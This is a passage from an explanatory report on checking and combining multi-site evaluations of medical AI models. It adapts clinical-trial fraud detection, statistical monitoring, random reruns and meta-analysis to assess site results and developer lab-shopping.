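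### Comparing reports with patients' records

The traditional method in clinical trials is source data verification. A monitor visits the hospital and compares the reported data with the original medical records, often for every patient. If a patient's date of death is 7 September 2003 on the trial form but 2004 in the hospital's notes, staff correct the form.

Checking a site's reported data against its original records is expensive. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that it takes 25% to 40% of a trial's budget. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, monitors spent 594 days at 63 sites to check the records of 486 cancer patients.

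The checks find few errors. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 trials. Only 3.7% of the data changed after hospitals first entered them, and source checking led to changes in a median of 1.1%. Most of the authors worked for drug companies, which pay for monitors to visit hospitals and would save money by cutting the visits. The visits seemed more useful for finding what hospitals had left out. Hospitals recorded about 12% of adverse events (medical problems that patients have during a trial) in the week after a monitor's check, so the check probably prompted some of those reports.

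Correcting the errors may not change a trial's conclusion either. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared results before and after monitors checked the records of all 533 patients. The estimated effect on survival was the same to two decimal places. The effect on tumour shrinkage did change, from an odds ratio of 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two datasets contained different scans. The monitors also missed four ineligible patients whom the trial team had already identified. Having monitors check dates of death cost about £21,400, while checking them against the national death register cost about £2,000.

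Source checking probably helps AI tests more than clinical trials. Random errors in a trial affect both groups of patients about equally, but even random labelling errors lower an accuracy score, which has no comparison group. Errors may also be more common in AI test data, since about a tenth of the FeTS cases the organisers reviewed had major errors, far more than in most trial data.

Sponsors now rarely need to check everything. The current good clinical practice guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug development, lets them check samples and adjust how much they check according to the risks, which is called risk-based monitoring. A sponsor might visit a hospital because its forms arrive late, or check only the data that determine the trial's main result. The guideline also lets sponsors analyse the data centrally to choose which sites to visit or, in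 some trials, to replace visits.

### What invented data look like

Central statistical monitoring relies on realistic data being hard to invent. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) and *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describe most of the following checks. The checks come from medicine, but several would work on AI test results.

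Invented numbers often vary too little. Real blood pressure differs between patients and from one visit to the next, but someone making up readings tends to stay close to a typical value. Similarly, if a model is right 92% of the time and a hospital tests it on 100 new patients each month, its monthly scores should have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The chance that all 12 scores in a year fall from 91% to 93% is about three in 100,000.

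People also tend to favour certain digits. Suppose a hospital reports 400 tumour volumes to one decimal place. Each final digit should appear about 40 times, but 0 and 5 appear 72 times each and the other eight digits 32 times each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from 40, each divided by 40:

χ² = 2 × (72 − 40)²/40 + 8 × (32 − 40)²/40 = 64

Chance alone would produce a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time. The hospital may have invented the volumes, or an honest radiologist may have rounded them.

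A related check, the GRIM test, shows whether a reported average is possible. With 200 X-rays, accuracy must be a multiple of half a percentage point, so a hospital that reports 92.3% has made a mistake somewhere. The coordinator needs only the score and the number of cases to check this.

Dates can also be suspicious. The people running a trial might look for clinic visits on Sundays or, as in *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, for several patients who joined on the same day or had identical patterns of visits. In an AI test, the coordinator can compare the time between download and upload with the computing time the job needs. If a job should take 86 hours, as the FeTS models did for 100 patients, a hospital with similar equipment that returned everything after ten hours would need to explain the difference.

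Correlations are harder to invent because someone making up data has to keep several columns consistent. Taller patients usually weigh more, and a patient's blood pressure in May usually resembles the same patient's in April. X-rays that one model gets wrong are often difficult for other models too. If two models are each wrong on 40 of 400 X-rays and someone has invented their results separately, the models will share only about four errors (400 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share about 20 at every other hospital, the coordinator should ask why this site is different.

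The last check measures how far a site is from the others on several measures at once. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the correlations between them. For two measures, expressed as numbers of standard deviations from the average, *z*₁ and *z*₂, with correlation *r*, the squared distance is

D² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose hospitals with older patients usually report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.8. One hospital's patients are 1.5 standard deviations older than average, yet its accuracy is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither figure is unusual alone, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 22.5, and only about 5% of ordinary sites would exceed 6. If the hospital's accuracy had been 1.5 standard deviations below average, D² would be 2.5.

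### The stroke trial with an invented treatment record

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which ran from 1989 to 1995, enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre enrolled 438 of them. Most were real stroke patients, but they had never received the trial drugs. Tests later showed that the centre's blood samples were mixtures of blood taken from a few people. The trial team began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. A court eventually convicted the centre's investigator. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite the case as one in which central checks found fraud that site visits had missed.

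de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed the trial without telling the analyst which centre was fraudulent or what it had done. Their software ran 838 tests on each centre and combined the results into one score, allowing for the natural differences between centres. It flagged five of the 60 centres and ranked the fraudulent one second. That centre had reported no minor adverse events at all, and its laboratory results and blood pressures varied too little.

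They then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the data. The software would have flagged the centre by May 1991, more than a year before the trial team's assessment, when the centre had enrolled 205 patients. But the data had already been cleaned of ordinary errors, which may have made the fraud easier to see. Several authors work for CluePoints, which sells the software.

Removing the centre hardly changed the trial's results. Excluding a site from a network of AI labs may change a model's overall score more, so the network should decide whether to exclude the site before anyone calculates the effect. Otherwise a developer could push to exclude whichever suspicious site gave the developer's model its lowest score.

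### False alarms and unusual patients

Suppose a coordinator runs ten checks on each of 30 honest sites and flags any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The expected number of flags is

30 × 10 × 0.05 = 15

If the checks are independent, each honest hospital has a 40% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so about 12 honest hospitals would come under suspicion. Checks on related measurements often raise flags together, so three flags at one hospital may be little more evidence than one. Proschan and Shaw (2020) show in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* that proving data inconsistent with chance is extremely difficult without knowing how the variables are correlated.

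Combining the checks into a single score reduces the expected number of false flags to 1.5. That may still be a large share of all flags. If two of the 30 sites are bad and the score has an 80% chance of catching each, the coordinator can expect 1.6 correct flags and 1.4 false ones.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. To keep the chance of any false flag among the stroke trial's 60 centres below 5%, the software would have needed a threshold of about 0.0008 (0.05/60) instead of 0.05. At that threshold, the fraudulent centre would not have been flagged in February 1992, when half its data were in. It would have been flagged by December, but the trial team was already suspicious by then. Detecting fraud early therefore requires being willing to investigate some honest sites.

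In the stroke trial, the centre that the software ranked first was honest. Its 113 patients were older and had more diseases than those at other centres, and they later had more severe bleeding and more abnormal test results. An AI network that discarded such a site would lose evidence that other hospitals with similar patients need.

The kind of anomaly can suggest its cause. Sicker patients should shift a site's averages, but their blood pressure readings should still vary. The coordinator can also check whether patients' ages and diagnoses explain an unusual score, or whether a reference model also did badly at the same site. Neither check is conclusive, because mislabelled X-rays can lower the scores of both the reference model and the model being tested.

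Statistical monitoring also misses errors that many sites share. If most hospitals discard blurred images that the protocol requires them to keep, the one hospital that keeps them will look unusual. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method only with at least five sites, and warn that it may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data.

### Whether flagged sites are worse

The strictest test of using warning signs to choose which sites to visit is TEMPER, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018). In three cancer trials, the researchers paired 42 sites that had warning signs, such as late forms or many unanswered queries, with 42 similar sites that had few or none. Monitors visited all of them, and reviewers who didn't know which group a site was in then checked how serious the problems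 were.

Monitors found at least one serious new problem at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the problems concerned patients' consent forms, which have no close equivalent in most AI tests. Excluding consent-form problems, the figures were 69% and 45%. The warning signs therefore had some value, but a coordinator who visited only flagged sites would miss many serious problems, so some visits should go to sites chosen at random.

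TEMPER mostly used simple warning signs instead of the statistical checks described above. A smaller study gives those checks more support. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* that a senior monitor found problems at 11 of 12 sites with high statistical scores, but at only 2 of 9 comparison sites. Most of the problems were minor signs of sloppy practice.

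The largest study, *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024), followed 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. After the trial teams investigated, 83% of the sites looked less unusual. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme anyway, and in two trials without such monitoring, 56% of the sites that would have been flagged also became less unusual. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of monitoring, because the researchers counted only the sites that teams had thought worth investigating in the monitored trials, but every unusual site in the other two, including any that were honest and had no reason to change. The study also couldn't show how many bad sites the software had missed.

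*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on such methods. Of the 21 that assessed effectiveness, most gave little information about whether the flagged concerns were real problems.

### Logs and random reruns at AI labs

Someone who invents an AI test result may need to make up only one number, such as 92%, whereas faking a clinical trial takes dozens of measurements for each patient, often over several years. A single number gives the coordinator very little to check. Detailed records are harder to invent, so the coordinator should ask for the result on each case and require labs to keep full logs. The logs should include the exact model version, the prompts and settings, every answer and mark, the times, and any runs or cases the lab discarded.

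If the lab publishes a hash of the log when it finishes, others can detect any later change to the log. Another lab can then mark the stored answers again without running the model, which should reveal faults like the one in Singapore's marking program in 2024. But a log can still be fake. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that even fabricated patient records can look statistically plausible. A language model could write thousands of convincing transcripts. Attestation would help where a lab can use it. Otherwise, somebody has to rerun some of the tests.

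Suppose a lab has issued 50 reports and five are false. If the coordinator reruns five at random, the probability of missing all the false ones is

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × (42/47) × (41/46) ≈ 0.58

so the chance of catching at least one is 42%. The table shows how this changes with the number of reruns.

| Reports rerun, out of 50 | Chance of a catch if 1 is false | Chance of a catch if 5 are false |
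|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 69% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Random reruns usually catch a lab that cheats regularly, but they often miss one that cheats only once. If the coordinator reruns ten of 50 evaluations and all ten match the original reports, it still can't be confident that the other 40 are sound. Even if 11 of the 50 reports were false, the ten reruns would have about a 6% chance of missing them all.

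The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false report. For agents, it often won't, because two honest runs can easily differ by ten points, as some did on LiveMCPBench. A lab that added five points to its score would probably go undetected. If a rerun exposes a false report only half the time, the chance of catching the lab with ten reruns falls from 69% to 42%. It may be better to rerun fewer reports several times each and compare the averages.

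The coordinator should choose which reports to rerun only after the lab has submitted them, because a lab that knew the selection in advance could take care over those reports alone. The coordinator should also choose who reruns them, since a checker whom the lab picks and pays has a reason to be lenient.

A second lab should first repeat the test with the first lab's software and settings. A large gap between the two results then suggests that the original was careless or invented. If the second lab repeats the test with its own software and settings, it may also find faults in the first lab's method, but a gap is then much weaker evidence of dishonesty, since honest labs can differ as widely as Singapore and Korea did.

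Hidden control cases are cheaper than a full rerun. The coordinator can mix transcripts like those in a proficiency test into a lab's ordinary marking, or include the same X-ray twice under different patient numbers. If someone invents results at random so that 92% are correct, the two results for a repeated X-ray will match about 85% of the time, and all 20 pairs from 20 repeated X-rays will match only 4% of the time. A model that gives the same answer each time will match on all 20. The two files must differ slightly, or their hashes would reveal the repeat, so the coordinator should check beforehand that the model gives the same answer for both versions. These ideas rest on arithmetic and on experience in other fields, so a network should try them on a small scale first.

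### When nobody else can see the data

Reruns are easiest when the hospital can share its test cases. If it can't, the rerun has to take place at the hospital while the coordinator's representative watches, or in an enclave if the hospital allows its encrypted data to leave. ICH permits monitors to read a trial's source records over a secure, read-only connection. A hospital could give a monitor similar access to a few cases, if privacy law allows it.

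A rerun on the same files will expose an invented score but not mistakes in the labels, because it uses the same labels. To find those mistakes, the monitor has to compare the labels of randomly chosen cases with the patients' records, including later tests that confirmed or ruled out pneumonia.

To find patients the hospital left out, the monitor also needs the hospital's full list of chest X-rays from the period. If 500 met the protocol's criteria and the hospital submitted only 400, a random 30 of the 500 will include about six that are missing from the test. Staff may have a good reason for some omissions, such as a patient's refusal to take part, but they should be able to show it.

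The model may also be unavailable if the developer offers it only through an API and has since updated or withdrawn it. The agreement to test a model should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version available until the checks are finished.

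## Combining the results of many sites

Once a network has checked its sites' results, it has to decide what overall figure to publish. Mitchell's example of a brain tumour model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another shows why this is difficult. The midpoint of the two scores, 79%, is 16 points off at both institutions. If the first institution had tested 900 scans and the second 100, the model would have been right on 91.8% of all scans, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the model did badly anywhere.

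### Four averages of the same five results

Suppose hospitals A to E have each tested the pneumonia model on their own patients. The last three columns of the table show each hospital's weight in three possible averages.

| Hospital | Cases | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Weight, all cases pooled | Weight, fixed effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 92% | 0.9 | 48% | 57% | 24% |
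| B | 400 | 90% | 1.5 | 19% | 19% | 23% |
| C | 400 | 86% | 1.7 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| D | 200 | 88% | 2.3 | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| E | 100 | 70% | 4.6 | 5% | 2% | 12% |

The simplest method is to pool the cases, which gives 1,870 correct out of 2,100, or 89.0%. Nearly half of those cases come from hospital A, so the result depends heavily on A's patients. Giving every hospital the same weight gives 85.2%, but then an unlucky sample of 100 patients at E matters as much as the 1,000 patients at A.

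Statisticians often weight results by their precision instead. If *y*ᵢ is a hospital's score and *s*ᵢ its standard error, the fixed-effect estimate is

fixed-effect mean = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ²

This comes to 90.0%, which is higher than the pooled figure because hospitals with high scores get extra weight. The estimated standard error of an accuracy score shrinks as the score approaches 100%, so a hospital that reported 100% would have an estimated standard error of zero and infinite weight.

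The fixed-effect method also assumes that the model's true accuracy is the same at every hospital and that the scores differ only by chance. A statistic called *Q* tests this:

*Q* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − fixed-effect mean)²

If there were no real differences between the *k* hospitals, *Q* would average *k* − 1, which is 4 here. The observed *Q* is 30.6, and chance alone would produce a value that high only about four times in a million.

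A random-effects model drops the assumption. It treats each hospital as having its own true accuracy, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance, τ² (tau squared), is the between-site variance. The most familiar estimate, by DerSimonian and Laird, is

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ)

or zero if that is negative. With the scores written as fractions, this is 26.6/14,484, or 0.0018, so τ is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Other estimators can give noticeably different values when there are so few hospitals. Each hospital's weight then becomes 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²). Because τ² is the same for everyone, the weights are much more even than before, and the average falls to 86.9%.

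A related figure, I², is the share of the variation between scores that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q* = 26.6/30.6 = 87%

A buyer who wants to know how much hospitals differ should look at τ. People often misread I² as that measure, but it also depends on how many patients each hospital tested. If every hospital had tested ten times as many patients and got the same score, I² would rise to 99% because there would be less chance variation, but τ would barely change, from 4.3 points to 4.6. Neither figure separates lab effects from population effects, so a τ of 4.3 points could come partly from sloppy labelling.

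### What to expect at the next hospital

A hospital that took no part in the test wants to know how the model would do on its own patients. The average can't tell it that, and neither can the confidence interval around the average, which shrinks as more hospitals join even if their results remain far apart. The hospital needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the differences between sites. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give the usual formula:

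prediction interval = random-effects mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the random-effects mean, here 2.2 points. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom and is 3.18 for a 95% interval from five hospitals. The result is 86.9 ± 15.3, or about 72% to 102%.

The prediction interval's upper limit of 102% is impossible. It arises because the formula assumes that hospitals' true accuracies are spread symmetrically around the mean, but at 87% there is much more room below than above. The usual remedy is to convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, do the calculation on that scale, and convert back. The average is then 86.7%, almost the same as before, but the prediction interval runs from 51% to 98%.

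The choice of scale matters with more sites too. Snell and colleagues combined results from 25 general practices for QRISK2, which predicts heart disease and strokes. They used the C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The average was very similar on the original and logit scales, but the prediction interval was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale. Using the original scale would have made QRISK2 look better than it probably is.

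Each figure for the five hospitals answers a different question:

| Figure | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All cases pooled | 89.0% | What share of these test cases did the model get right? |
| Equal weights | 85.2% | What was the average score of these five hospitals? |
| Fixed effect | 90.0% | If accuracy is the same everywhere, what is it? |
| Random effects | 86.9% | What is the average accuracy across hospitals like these? |
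| τ | 4.3 points | How much does accuracy really vary between hospitals? |
| Prediction interval (logit scale) | 51% to 98% | How accurate might the model be at another such hospital? |

An interval from 51% to 98% is too wide to be much use to a buyer. It is this wide partly because five hospitals are too few to estimate τ well and partly because of hospital E. Without E, the random-effects average rises to 89.3%, τ falls to 2.4 points, and the interval runs from 69% to 97%. By contrast, *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* combined 35 estimates, and leaving out any one of them made no material difference. A network with only a few sites should publish its results with each site left out in turn.

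### Metrics that need more care

The C-statistic is the same as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the proportion of all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without in which the model gives the patient with pneumonia the higher risk score. Ties count as half.

Pooling patients from different hospitals creates pairs that no doctor would compare. For example, a useless model might recognise which hospital an X-ray comes from and give every patient there the same score. At one hospital, 80 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and everyone scores 0.8. At the other, 20 of 100 have it, and everyone scores 0.2. Within each hospital, every sick patient ties with every healthy one, so the AUC is 0.5. But when the coordinator pools the 200 patients, the AUC is 0.80, because most of the sick patients are at the hospital with the high scores.

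Real models can do something similar. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe one that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on factors such as age and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on details such as the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

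The coordinator should therefore calculate the AUC within each hospital and combine the results on the logit scale. Even then, the hospitals' AUCs aren't fully comparable. Van Calster and colleagues point out that similar patients are harder to rank, so a model's AUC can be lower at a hospital with a narrow range of patients even if the model works just as well for each of them.

Averaging other metrics can mislead because they are fractions whose denominators differ between sites. If 9 of a model's 10 alarms are correct at one hospital and 99 of its 990 are correct at another, the average of the two rates is 50%, yet only 10.8% of all the alarms are correct. Ratios of expected to observed cases have a different problem. If a model predicts half as many cases as occur at one hospital and twice as many at another, the ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which suggests that the model generally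 predicts too many. Snell and colleagues recommend averaging the logarithms, which gives a ratio of 1 here. This average is fairer, but it makes a model that is badly wrong at both hospitals look perfect, so the coordinator should publish the individual ratios too.

Sites also have to agree on what they are measuring before anyone combines the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's performance varied substantially with the definition of sepsis, even within a single health system.

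### A sepsis model at four health systems

Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the health record software company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, without sharing any patient data between sites.

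| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

With so many visits, the 95% confidence interval for each AUC extends only about 0.01 either side, so chance doesn't explain the differences. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. The model also did worse at the two sites made up only of large specialist hospitals, whose patients stay longer and have more complex illnesses. They cite an earlier study of a sepsis model at nine US hospitals in one network, which also linked performance to how complex the patients were and how common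 sepsis was.

A hospital setting up the model most needs to know which alarm threshold to use at its own site, and an average AUC would not show this. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of the cases in the analysis. A hospital there that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer.

The exclusions in the last row of the table also affect how the sites compare. Epic advises against using the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory, although the published sensitivity is 60% at both.

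Four sites are also too few to predict how well the model would perform at a fifth. Calculated on the logit scale, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a new site runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, so the results come from four slightly different models and are useful only to hospitals that would tune it the same way.

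Larger collections of results still show wide variation. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 34 reports and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 but a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. Those reports covered different models, which accounts for some of the spread. Van Calster and colleagues describe a single model that predicts whether patients with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. The model could therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred in one place and only about half the true number in another.

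### Limiting the damage from one bad site

Central monitoring won't catch every false result, so the coordinator may want an average that one bad site can't move far. If hospital E falsely reported 100% accuracy on 10,000 cases instead of 70% on 100, the pooled accuracy of the five hospitals would rise from 89.0% to 98.3%. Any method that gives more weight to bigger samples is vulnerable to this kind of lie, although the coordinator could check the reported number of cases against the dataset the hospital registered before the test.

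The median is much harder to move. E's false report would raise it only from 88% to 90%, and no single hospital could push it outside the range of the other hospitals' scores. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, would also rise from 88% to 90%. The median resists false reports as long as fewer than half of the sites submit them.

But a robust average can't be used to distinguish a dishonest hospital from one with unusual patients. The median would be 88% whether E had honestly reported 70% or 20%, so the coordinator should publish the median alongside the individual scores. If the median is far from the ordinary average, there is good reason to look more closely at the sites causing the difference.

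Robust averages are also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because a coordinator that sees only a total can't find the median. The hospitals could form groups of three or four that each reveal only a total, and the coordinator could take the median of the groups' averages. Each hospital's score would be less private, and one false report would distort its whole group's result.

### The worst site and the smallest groups

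*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, calls for site-by-site results instead of pooled averages alone. The lowest score, hospital E's 70% in the example, deserves attention but probably understates the model's accuracy there, because the lowest of several scores is usually low partly through bad luck. Even if a model were 88% accurate everywhere, the lowest score from ten hospitals with 100 cases each would be about 83% on average.

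The random-effects model offers a correction, which moves each score towards the average according to how uncertain it is:

estimate for a site = average + (τ² / (τ² + *s*ᵢ²)) × (site's score − average)

For E, the fraction is 0.47, so the estimate is 86.9 − 0.47 × 16.9, or about 79%. For A, it is 0.96, and the score hardly changes. The correction assumes that E is an ordinary member of the group. If E is different in some way, such as using an old scanner that no other hospital has, 79% is too high. Testing another few hundred of E's patients would be better than relying on either the original score or the corrected one.

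A model can also perform poorly for a group of patients at every site even when each site's overall score looks normal. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, within one hospital, 95.1% of the clinical measurements studied had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may come from different numbers of patients, since a weak association is easier to detect in a large group. The machine learning models were more stable across departments than simple scoring rules.

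Networks are especially useful for measuring accuracy on small groups of patients. If 5% of patients are over 85, hospital E has only about five of them, but the five hospitals together have 105. With 105 patients and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a serious problem.

Results by group also help a new hospital predict the model's score there from its mix of clear-cut and difficult cases. The prediction holds only if the model's score on each type of case is the same at every hospital and the hospitals agree on which cases are difficult.

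### When sites drop out

All these averages leave out hospitals that never reported. If their reasons have nothing to do with the model's accuracy, the averages are only less precise. In FeTS, for example, most of the missing results were due to incompatible graphics processors. But a hospital that sees its score before releasing it may hold back a low one, perhaps because staff are embarrassed or suspect a mistake. A developer may also have reasons to discourage publication.

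If E had withheld its 70% result, the network would have reported an average of 89.3% instead of 86.9%, and the hospitals' results would have looked much more alike. Readers would have been too confident that the model works everywhere.

Missing sites can even reverse a comparison. For example, a rival model might be one point less accurate than the first at all five hospitals but unable to run on E's computers. Its equally weighted average over the other four would be 88.0%, while the first model's average over all five is 85.2%, so the worse model would appear almost 3 points better. Comparing the models only at hospitals that ran both gives the right order, 89.0% to 88.0%, but doesn't measure how the rival would do at E.

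The coordinator can also calculate how much a missing result could matter. If a sixth hospital registered 400 cases but never reported its results, the pooled accuracy over all 2,500 cases must lie between 74.8%, if the model got all 400 wrong, and 90.8%, if it got them all right. If the model did as badly there as at E, the pooled accuracy would be 86.0%. For these calculations, the network has to publish a list of every site that agreed to take part, the number of cases each registered, and the reason any site did not report.

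### Whether an average can justify use at a new hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that results from other hospitals are the wrong basis for deciding whether to use a model. Researchers often choose test sites because their data are available, not because the sites resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on information about how a hospital works, which differs from place to place. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

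They propose that every hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. The hospital could first test the model on past records, then run it in silent mode, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but doctors don't act on its predictions.

The prediction intervals above support their main point, since knowing that a model's accuracy at a hospital will probably be between 51% and 98% isn't enough to justify adopting it there. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend local testing before use. They say that good, consistent results from tens of varied sites would be reassuring but wouldn't guarantee success at the next one.

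Many hospitals can't do a good local test. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, reports that a reliable assessment needs at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. If 8% of patients have pneumonia, a hospital needs about 1,250 X-rays to reach 100 cases. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a network in which two of three sites had too few patients to meet guidelines for adapting a model locally. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that several studies of rural hospitals also mentioned a lack of people to train and check models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which argues for local evaluation, reports that only 61% of US hospitals using predictive models tested the models' accuracy locally, and 44% checked for bias.

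A hospital that tests alone also has nothing to compare its result with, so it may blame the model for its own labelling errors. And someone has to decide which models are worth testing locally. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the evidence to the claim. A hospital using a model only on its own patients mainly needs local tests, while a developer claiming its model works elsewhere needs results from several institutions.

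A hospital can also combine the network's results with its own test. Suppose a new hospital tests the pneumonia model on 50 patients and the model gets 80% right, with a standard error of 5.7 points. The five-hospital network's best prediction for a new hospital was 86.9%, with a standard error of 4.8 points (the square root of τ² + SE²). Weighting the two by precision gives an estimate of 84.0%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The hospital would have had to test about 120 patients to get the same precision from its own data alone. This calculation treats τ as known, but five hospitals are too few to estimate it precisely, so the real gain would be smaller. The combined estimate would also be misleading for a hospital whose patients are unlike any in the network.

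Any evidence a hospital starts with will go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues describe what happened in Great Britain and Ireland to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

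## How developers can shop for a favourable lab

A developer that commissions its own tests decides which labs to approach and may also decide which results buyers see. It has little room to choose among results when a network publishes the results from every site.

Suppose a group of hospitals won't consider a pneumonia model that scores below 90%. A developer whose model might fall short could look for a lab with lenient methods or one whose patients are easy to diagnose. It could also send the model to several labs and publish only the best result. These are all lab shopping, but a rule that stops one may not stop another.

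### Choosing a lab for its methods or its patients

An honest lab can still be lenient. It may discard blurred images, or accept answers that another lab would mark wrong. A developer that has used many labs will know their habits better than buyers do. Model B, for example, did 23 points better with Singapore's software than with Korea's on the same scenarios. If the two institutes sold their tests, a developer that knew this would have a reason to choose Singapore's.

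The choice of patients can matter just as much. The X-ray model that scores 92% at a community hospital and 86% at a referral hospital would score 95% at a clinic where 19 cases in 20 are clear-cut. That figure is correct for the clinic's patients, and a rerun would confirm it. It is misleading only if the developer presents it as the model's general accuracy.

Choosing a lab whose data matches a model's intended use can also be good practice. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry group, has proposed a network of labs that each hold data representing their own part of the country. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*, a report on the group's 2024 summit, gives the example of a developer taking a model meant mainly for urban Black patients to a lab with data on such patients. But a developer that can choose its lab could also avoid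 one with data on patients for whom its model often fails. Buyers could hardly tell the two motives apart, but they could check whether the developer's claims extend beyond the population on which the lab tested the model.

### The best of several honest results

Publishing the best of several results requires no inside knowledge and no lenient lab. Suppose that labs' scores for the same model follow a normal distribution around its true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is slightly less than the 3.4 points among the three institutes' first GSM8K scores. The average of the highest of *n* scores is then

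expected best score = true accuracy + 3 × *e*ₙ points

where *e*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five labs and 1.54 for ten.

If the model's true accuracy is 88% and the pass mark is 90%, a single lab will pass it about 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* labs passes it is 1 − (1 − 0.2525)ⁿ.

| Labs tried | How far the best score is above the truth, on average | Chance that at least one lab reports 90% or more |
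|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 25% |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 44% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 58% |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 77% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 95% |

If the developer stops as soon as one lab reports the 90% it needs to pass, it will pay for about four tests on average instead of ten.

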